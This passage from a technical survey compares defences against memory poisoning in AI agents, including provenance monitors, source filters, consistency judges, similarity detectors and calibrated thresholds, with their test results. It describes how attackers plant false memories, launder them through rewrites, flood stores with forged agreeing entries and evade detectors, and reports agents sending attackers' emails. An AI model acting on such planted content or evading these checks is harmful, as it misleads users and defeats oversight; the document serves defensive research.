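A gate uses the levels to decide whether the agent can take sensitive actions, such as sending an email or a payment. Entries with an untrusted history remain available for ordinary questions. In scripted tests of three attacks, all three succeeded without a defence, two against signatures alone, and none against MemLineage. The scripts fixed the agent's behaviour, so these tests check the mechanism and don't estimate how often an attack would work.

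Tests with real models were small. An agent summarised an untrusted document in one session and retrieved the summary in another. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini sent it in 2 of 10. The email never went out with MemLineage in place. A third model, GPT-5.2, never tried to send it.

Ouyang and Hou also tried to defeat their own system. Three attacks succeeded with the default settings: one in which the agent saved a note without recording its parent, one in which the untrusted parent's weight was only 0.2, and one in which the content passed through five rewrites. Stricter settings stopped all three, but the setting that refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent also blocked a legitimate reminder that a user had stored directly.

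In 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a gate that blocked actions whenever untrusted text was present allowed none of the actions the user wanted. MemLineage can instead check each part of an action separately. For example, it can require a payment's recipient to come from a trusted bill, even if an untrusted note is also in the context. This method blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and allowed nine of the user's actions to be completed. It needs reliable labels for the source of each value, which the tests supplied.

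### Louck's proof and its assumptions

Louck argues that if an attacker can break the history of where a memory entry came from, relying on that history is no safer than relying on wording the attacker can choose. In Louck's design, a separate program called a monitor records each entry's origin when the system writes the entry. Anything made from untrusted text stays untrusted, including a trusted tool's output if the agent gave the tool untrusted input.

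Suppose the agent is about to send a database backup to a server address. The monitor decides as follows:

1. If no untrusted memory suggested the address, it allows the action.
2. If one did, it allows the action when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the address.
3. Without that confirmation, it allows the action only if the user approves this exact action. The approval works once.
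4. Otherwise, it blocks the action.

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an entry's authority by laundering it, and reports that a defence is malleable if it relies on an entry's content or on a history derived from that content. Louck also reports that an attack can succeed if the entry's origin isn't recorded when the entry is written, and that with this record and the rules above, no untrusted memory can cause a consequential action without confirmation or approval.

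These results come from model checking, in which a program examines every state that a simplified system can reach. Louck's model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and the full design was safe in all 3,270 reachable states. Louck also checked that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and argues by hand that this holds for memories of any size. There is no complete machine-checked proof for the general case yet.

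The proof assumes that the monitor always has access to an entry's true origin. In the model, paraphrasing changes an entry's text and recorded history but can't change its origin, so the safety of the full design follows fairly directly. For the assumption to hold in a real agent, the channels need authentication and the monitor has to detect when a note draws on an untrusted page. Louck acknowledges that tracing which retrieved value an agent used is unsolved for models whose workings are hidden, and that an agent might assemble a harmful value from several harmless-looking pieces.

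Louck then tested five approaches on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The rates below are averages across the models.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Recorded history, in the style of MemLineage | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking within one session only | 84% | 68% |
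| Louck's design | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. Louck's design asked the user to approve legitimate actions that lacked it. The tests gave the monitor the correct origins, so the zeros mainly confirm that the software follows its rules.

The 47% for recorded history comes from Louck's version of that approach, which treats an entry as trusted when its history is unclear. With the opposite default, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0% in a smaller test. Attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, and the defence blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history. Louck accepts that a history system could close the remaining gap by attaching the true origin to each value. The two designs are therefore more alike than the theorem suggests, and both depend on tracking content through every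 rewrite.

In one of Louck's experiments, a language model gave each memory a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the system blocked memories at or above a cut-off. The test covered 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions on three models.

| Cut-off for blocking | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4% | 33% |
| 20 | 19% | 85% |
| 50 | 22% | 89% |
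| 75 | 26% | 100% |
| 100 | 56% | 100% |

No cut-off stopped every attack while allowing any legitimate action, because laundered and legitimate memories look too similar.

Louck also connected the monitor to Mem0. The attack success rate across six models fell from 50% to 0%, and the agents completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions both with and without the monitor. Mem0 rewrote the stored text as usual, but the monitor kept the text's origins in a separate record that the rewriting couldn't change.

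The design is weaker when an attacker controls trusted sources. In Louck's tests, when the rules required two confirmations, attacks failed with one compromised source but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations stopped these attacks. Attacks using two compromised sources from the same organisation also succeeded 67% of the time until the monitor counted those sources as one.

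Louck's rules cover only consequential actions. If a colleague asks which database production uses, the agent can still answer "MongoDB" based on the planted page. The system can show the colleague where the answer came from, but it doesn't prevent the mistake.

A record can also misrepresent a user's instructions even when every message in it came from the user. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), which studies agents that shorten their context during a session, points out that somebody could repeat, reorder or omit a user's genuine messages. If an engineer writes "run the backup" and then "wait until Friday", a record that keeps only the first message contains the engineer's real words but omits the instruction to wait. The paper's gate therefore requires the user's complete messages in their original order.

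### Source filters in Zep

Some products already support a simple form of source trust. Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* explains that the developer's software labels each piece of data entering Zep's memory service with details such as its source and whether anyone has reviewed it. Zep copies these labels to every fact and summary it derives from that data, which is a basic form of taint tracking.

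The agent can then limit a search to certain sources. For a backup script, it might search only reviewed entries from the company's configuration files, while in an ordinary conversation it could search everything. Zep recommends filtering before the search ranks its results. Otherwise, an attacker who floods the store with planted entries can push genuine ones out of the results, and filtering out the planted entries afterward doesn't bring the genuine ones back.

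Customers on Zep's enterprise plan can also restrict what each agent can read. If a fact draws on both a customer database and a web page, an agent restricted to the database can't see it. This caution has the same drawback as Karunanidhi's larger weight. If Zep merged a planted web page with a true fact, the agent would lose access to the fact.

A newer false claim can still displace a true fact in searches that don't use a filter. Zep keeps the old fact and marks it as invalid, which helps an investigator find out what happened. Deleting the false claim doesn't bring the old fact back, so somebody has to restore it by hand.

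Zep's account is a vendor's description and includes no measurements of how well the filters work. Zep acknowledges that filtering separates sources without making any of them trustworthy, and that the labels are only as reliable as the code that assigns them. It advises developers to base the labels on the authenticated route the data arrived through, never on the text or a model's reading of it.

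## Checks that do not rest on one score

Source labels don't show whether a claim is true, so a memory system can also compare the claim with other evidence, such as its other memories, users' recent requests or the live system that the claim describes. This does little to verify the claim if whatever made it false would also have corrupted the other evidence.

### When a second source counts

A second source corroborates a claim only if it is independent of the first. Suppose two engineers each name the wrong database 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If half of each engineer's errors come from an outdated wiki page that both have read, both are wrong in at least 5% of cases. Asking more people who have read the same page can't bring the chance that everyone is wrong below 5%.

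A practical test is whether the second source would have differed if the first had been wrong. A query to the live server would still return PostgreSQL even if a web page named a different database, but a summary of that page would repeat the mistake. If the memory may be under attack, it also matters whether someone who can change the first source can change the second.

Attackers can create false agreement among memory entries. *MemIncept* describes an attack that generates a set of harmless-looking requests to bias an agent in combination, because a single record strong enough to bias it alone tends to look suspicious. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes FARMA, which floods a memory store with forged reasoning records that all agree. Any check based on a majority of entries then favours the attacker.

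### Agreement across lines of reasoning

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, look for disagreement in what the memories would lead an agent to do. Their example is the stored rule "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which seems reasonable until the agent is handling a phishing message. The check has four steps:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four in the main tests.
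2. For each memory separately, a model works out a response and condenses its reasoning into a chain of linked items.
3. A judge model compares the chains and marks any that are unsafe or inconsistent with the others.
4. The agent makes its plan from the remaining memories. The system keeps the rejected chains as "lessons", and the agent has to reconsider a plan that resembles one.

The method assumes that most memories have not been poisoned. Wei and colleagues tested it against the AgentPoison attack on a health records agent and on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows end-to-end attack success without and with the defence for two retrievers, DPR and REALM.

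| Model and retriever | Health records | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% → 36% | 36% → 23% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 36% | 48% → 43% |
| GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% → 13% | 28% → 18% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 6% | 54% → 34% |

The paper's summary claims a reduction of over 95% in attack success. That matches the retrieval stage on health records, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but the end-to-end reductions in the table range from 11% to 94%. Against the query-only attack by Dong and colleagues, success fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

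The evidence on false alarms is indirect and comes from accuracy on ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o mini and DPR, accuracy on health records fell from 83% to 71%, while accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 63% to 77%. The check also needs extra model calls for every retrieved memory, and on health records it increased the text the models processed from 3,600 to 7,800 tokens.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a single number, the distance between each chain's embedding and the average embedding of all the chains. Of the five cut-offs they tested, the best still let 72% of attacks succeed, and the strictest let all of them succeed.

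Retrieving more memories strengthened the defence. Attack success on health records fell from 42% with two memories to 4% with eight. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found the opposite, but their store held few legitimate entries, whereas the extra memories here were evidently mostly legitimate.

An attacker who can write many entries can remove that advantage. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails against FARMA, whose forged entries become the majority. The paper proposes a rival defence, which could bias this result, but the failure follows directly from A-MemGuard's assumption that most memories are honest.

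### Unusual closeness to users' questions

The MEMSAD detector, by Gowda, checks each entry for this closeness before the system stores it. It keeps a list of recent requests and gives each candidate c a score:

s(c) = ½ × (highest similarity to any recent request) + ½ × (average similarity to all of them)

The detector rejects the candidate if its score, s(c), is above μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of 50 entries known to be harmless. In the main tests, κ was 2. The check takes about two milliseconds per entry.

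Gowda's coupling theorem concerns a simpler score, which uses only an entry's highest similarity to a request. For the request that the entry matches best, the retriever ranks the entry by this same score. Any small shift of the entry's embedding that makes it less suspicious therefore also lowers its rank. Conversely, Gowda proves that if a detector's score doesn't always rise with the retrieval score, an attacker can find a way to rank an entry highly without detection.

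The theorem doesn't show that a poisoned entry will score above the threshold. A separate guarantee does, but only if the entry is closer to the target question than every harmless reference entry by a sufficient margin and the target question is among the recent requests. A weaker version of the coupling holds for the combined score in the formula, under a further assumption.

The table gives results for three attacks on a store of 1,000 artificial entries. The InjecMEM attack plants broadly worded entries to match many questions. The last column shows how many entries escaped detection when the attacker knew the detector's settings and replaced four or five words in each entry with synonyms.

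| Attack | Detected | AUROC | Escaped after synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0% | 0.87 | 100% |
| MINJA | 40% | 0.91 | 80% |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 0.82 | 100% |

The detector raised no false alarms, and the statistical upper limit on their rate was 0.4%. It ranked poisoned entries above harmless ones fairly well, as measured by AUROC, but a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms missed most of the poisoned entries. Detection of AgentPoison rose to 100% when Gowda calibrated the detector for requests containing the trigger phrase, which a defender wouldn't normally know.

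The theorem doesn't cover synonym substitution, because an attacker who changes whole words can't shift an embedding smoothly in any chosen direction. The substitutions lowered similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02 and didn't reduce retrieval. The escape rates overstate the effect of the substitutions, though, because the detector was already missing most of these entries.

A combination of detectors caught every attack without a false alarm. Half of its weight went to a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the system puts into legitimate entries, and the watermark alone also caught every attack. Watermarking requires control over every route into memory, and Gowda notes that it fails silently when an agent's automatic storage bypasses that control.

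### Screening at storage and at retrieval

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents an attack on assistants that handle email, and a defence. In the attack, called GhostWriter, the attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false claim, such as a change to a colleague's address. The assistant processes its inbox automatically and stores the claim. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

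The tests covered 16 scenarios, each run five times, on five memory systems with four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The planted content entered memory in about 98% of attempts and changed the agent's later behaviour in about 60%. Prompt-injection detectors helped little when the email stated a false fact or made a polite request. One detector that used GPT-5.4 mini caught 85% of the emails written as commands but only 6% of the politely worded ones.

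The defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model judge each candidate memory before storage. Torres and colleagues compared three policies. The loosest asks only whether the memory will be useful. The middle policy asks the model for four scores from 0 to 1 and combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

It stores the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2.

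A fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is 0 whatever its source. With a utility of 1 and no trust, the claim that production uses MongoDB would have a usefulness of 0.6 and pass. Even a false workflow rule from an untrusted email would score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and pass. Only a direct instruction, at 0.8, would fail. This probably helps explain why the policy still let through 70 to 84% of the planted content with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

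The strictest policy uses seven scores, on each of which 1 is safe. It rejects a memory immediately if the score for potential harm is below 0.6. It then computes:

final score = 0.6 × average(sensitivity, source trust) + 0.4 × average(contradiction, instruction, verifiability, justification)

A memory needs a score of at least 0.4 to pass, and a second model then checks whether the first model shows signs of manipulation. Suppose the MongoDB claim scores 0 for source trust, contradiction and verifiability but 1 on the rest. Its final score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it passes. The first score therefore has to be low enough to block it. The scoring guide assigns a potential-harm score of 0 to anything that could change the agent's behaviour, but a true note about the database could change its behaviour just as much.

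In the tests, the strictest policy let through an average of 15% of the planted content with three of the models and 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. A-MAC, which selects memories for usefulness, let through 84%.

AM-Sentry's second part screens memories at retrieval. A judge drops a memory if it is irrelevant, contains directions for the agent, makes unverifiable claims from an untrusted source, or contradicts trusted information. With this screen and the strictest policy together, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with three models, and 20% succeeded with Llama.

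In a simulated working week, the score for matching the reference answers fell only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models, and the choice of tools was largely unaffected. Some facts changed during the week, such as deadlines that were extended, but the main averages combine changed and unchanged facts, so they could hide a tendency to reject genuine updates.

Torres and colleagues set the weights by intuition and didn't test AM-Sentry against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could word a harmful rule as a plain fact. The storage policy also judges each candidate by itself, and Gao and colleagues found this kind of check weak against false content split across several entries.

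### A judge with a bounded false-alarm rate

A judge model that returns a suspicion score needs a cut-off, which developers usually pick by hand. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, presents a way to derive the cut-off from clean examples. The method comes from conformal prediction, which sets thresholds so that the share of future examples crossing them has a known limit.

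MemShield examines the batch of entries that the system retrieves for one request, normally four. The judge gives each entry a probability of being malicious, and the highest of these becomes the batch's score. The developer scores N clean batches and chooses a threshold near the top of their range. The chance of flagging a new clean batch is then at most:

α + 1/(N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, this is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082.

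The bound comes from ranking the scores. Suppose the threshold is the second highest of the 30 clean scores. If a new clean batch resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, and the probability of that is 2/31, or 6.5%. This argument works for any judge and any pattern of scores, but it fails if clean batches later change, for instance because the company begins a new kind of project.

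This calculation includes no poisoned batches, so it gives no upper bound on how much poison the judge misses. For example, a judge that scored every entry at 0.5 would never raise a false alarm, but it would also miss every attack.

The threshold can reveal one kind of weak judge before any attack. A threshold near 1 means that the judge already rates some clean batches as almost certainly malicious, which leaves no room for poisoned batches to score higher. With Mistral 7B, the threshold was 1.0 and the judge caught no poisoned batches. A lower threshold doesn't prove that the judge is good, since Llama 70B didn't have this problem yet caught only 31% of the poisoned batches.

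MemShield therefore first runs another test that checks for signs of manufactured agreement without using the text. The test uses three numbers: the share of pairs of entries written close together in time, the overlap among their writers, and the largest share of entries from one context, such as a chat session. In the presenters' example, one writer added three of the four retrieved entries within seconds of each other in one session. The three numbers are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, which give a combined score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78.

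| Model | Poison caught by judge alone | Poison caught by both tests | False alarms from both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 31% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B | 64% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 56% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 6.4% |

The first test alone also caught 99%, so the judge added almost nothing to detection here. Every attack in these experiments planted at least two of the retrieved entries, as the method requires.

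False alarms averaged 9.6%, above the 8.2% bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the judge. The first test has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean batches exceed it, so the two tests together could flag up to about 13% of clean batches. Deshmukh and Das nevertheless describe the combined results as within the 8.2% bound in the abstract of the paper behind the talk. They also count 12 attacks there, while the slides list two.

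In the slides, the judge is called 67.8% less often, but that reduction depends on the mix of test cases. Each setting had 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones. If the first test flags 99% of the poisoned batches and 5% of the clean ones, it decides about 61 of the 90, or 68%, without the judge. In a store that nobody is attacking, it would decide only about 5%, and the judge would score four entries for nearly every request.

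Most alarms are also false when attacks are rare. If one batch in 1,000 is poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 9.6% produces about 96 false alarms for every true one.

When Deshmukh and colleagues tested attackers who adapted, detection fell to 73% if the attacker used several writers and to 87% if the attacker spread the entries out in time. Disguising all three signals reduced it to 47%. A single planted entry leaves no such pattern.

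### Looking the fact up

All these checks examine the text of a memory, its neighbours or its metadata. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that looking for unusual entries and checking signatures can both fail when an attacker takes over a plugin with permission to write to memory, because the attacker can then produce ordinary-looking entries with valid signatures. The paper reports that one defence of each type failed in its tests. It proposes verifying what actually happened.

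The Amazon Web Services guide *Secure agent memory and state* recommends validating everything that enters memory, including tool results and consolidated memories. It also recommends a grounding check, which compares important model outputs with their source text and can catch invented details, and a cryptographic check on every read, which can detect later tampering. An accurate copy of a false web page would still pass both the grounding check and the cryptographic check.

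An agent can check facts about the present against a system of record, the source an organisation treats as authoritative for that kind of information. Examples are a staff directory, a billing system or the live configuration of a service. Before writing the backup script, the coding agent could read the live service's connection settings, connect with read-only access and check what software the server runs. In Kwon's access-control tests, a reliable directory was enough to correct a false memory.

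The agent has to take the server's address for the lookup from the live configuration, because a planted memory could supply the address of an attacker's server. Checking whichever server answers is also unsafe, since a company may leave its old PostgreSQL server running for weeks after a migration. The lookup should come just before the action, so that the fact has little time to change.

Checking a memory against a system of record adds delay and requires permissions that an operator may not want to give an agent. The system may also be offline or wrong. Many useful memories, such as why a team rejected a design or how a customer likes to receive bad news, have no such record, so the agent must either use them unchecked or do without them.

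Saving the outcome of a check can help with later work. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's labels, links between conflicting entries and usage figures alongside each memory's confidence. It is designed for records of past tasks, and its tests did not include attackers. It beat the strongest rival memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The margin was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on web tasks in WebArena and 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks. Using the verifier only once, as a filter, gave a smaller improvement.

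### Asking a person

When there is no system of record, or when a mistake would be hard to reverse, the agent can ask a person. This adds evidence only if that person knows something the memory doesn't contain. The colleague who requested the backup script had to ask which database production uses, so their approval would prove little. The engineer who runs the database could give a reliable answer.

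The approval request should show the exact action, the memory it relies on, where that memory came from and any entry that contradicts it. If the request contains only "Run the MongoDB backup?", the person may approve a claim they haven't seen.

Human reviewers are slow, and they stop reading carefully when requests are frequent. Qi and colleagues' storage policy sent most candidate memories to a reviewer, which would be hard to sustain in a busy team. The Memory Decision Layer abstains on risky questions, which needs no reviewer but leaves the task undone.

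### The database claim under each check

The table shows how the checks apply to the planted claim and to an honest report that the company has moved to MongoDB. In both cases, the store already holds trusted notes naming PostgreSQL.

| Check | Planted claim | Honest report of a migration |
|---|---|---|
| A-MemGuard | Likely rejects it if most retrieved notes lead to PostgreSQL | Likely rejects the first report for the same reason |
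| MEMSAD | Stores it unless it closely matches recent questions | Stores it unless it closely matches recent questions |
| AM-Sentry, middle policy | Stores it as a useful fact | Stores it as a useful fact |
| AM-Sentry, retrieval screen | Drops it because it contradicts trusted notes | May drop it too, especially if it came from outside |
| MemShield | Flags several copies planted together, but may miss a single one | May flag a burst of notes from the migration team |
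| Live server | Shows that the claim is false | Shows that the PostgreSQL notes are out of date |
| Database engineer | Corrects it | Confirms it |

A-MemGuard doesn't suit this example well. Torres and colleagues consider it unsuitable for stores of plain facts, which don't provide lines of reasoning to compare. If it did reject the first honest report, it would also save the reasoning as a lesson, and the agent might then resist later reports of the same migration.

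MemShield could mistake the migration team for an attacker because both leave the same traces. If one engineer writes three of the four retrieved notes in a single session, the batch gets the same 0.91 as the planted batch in the presenters' example.

Only checking with the server or the engineer can distinguish the two cases, because what they report depends on which database the company actually runs. The easier checks still help limit how much suspicious text reaches the agent and decide which routine claims to examine more closely.

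Before a consequential action, the agent can decide whether to check a memory by comparing the time the check takes with the time it is expected to save. Suppose a failed backup would lose ten hours of work and reading the server's settings takes ten seconds. The lookup is worthwhile if the chance that the memory is wrong is above 10/36,000, or 1 in 3,600. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.99 leaves a 1 in 100 chance of error, so the agent should read the settings. Asking the engineer might take 15 minutes of work, which is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1 in 40. At 0.99 the agent could skip that question, but only if nobody is attacking.
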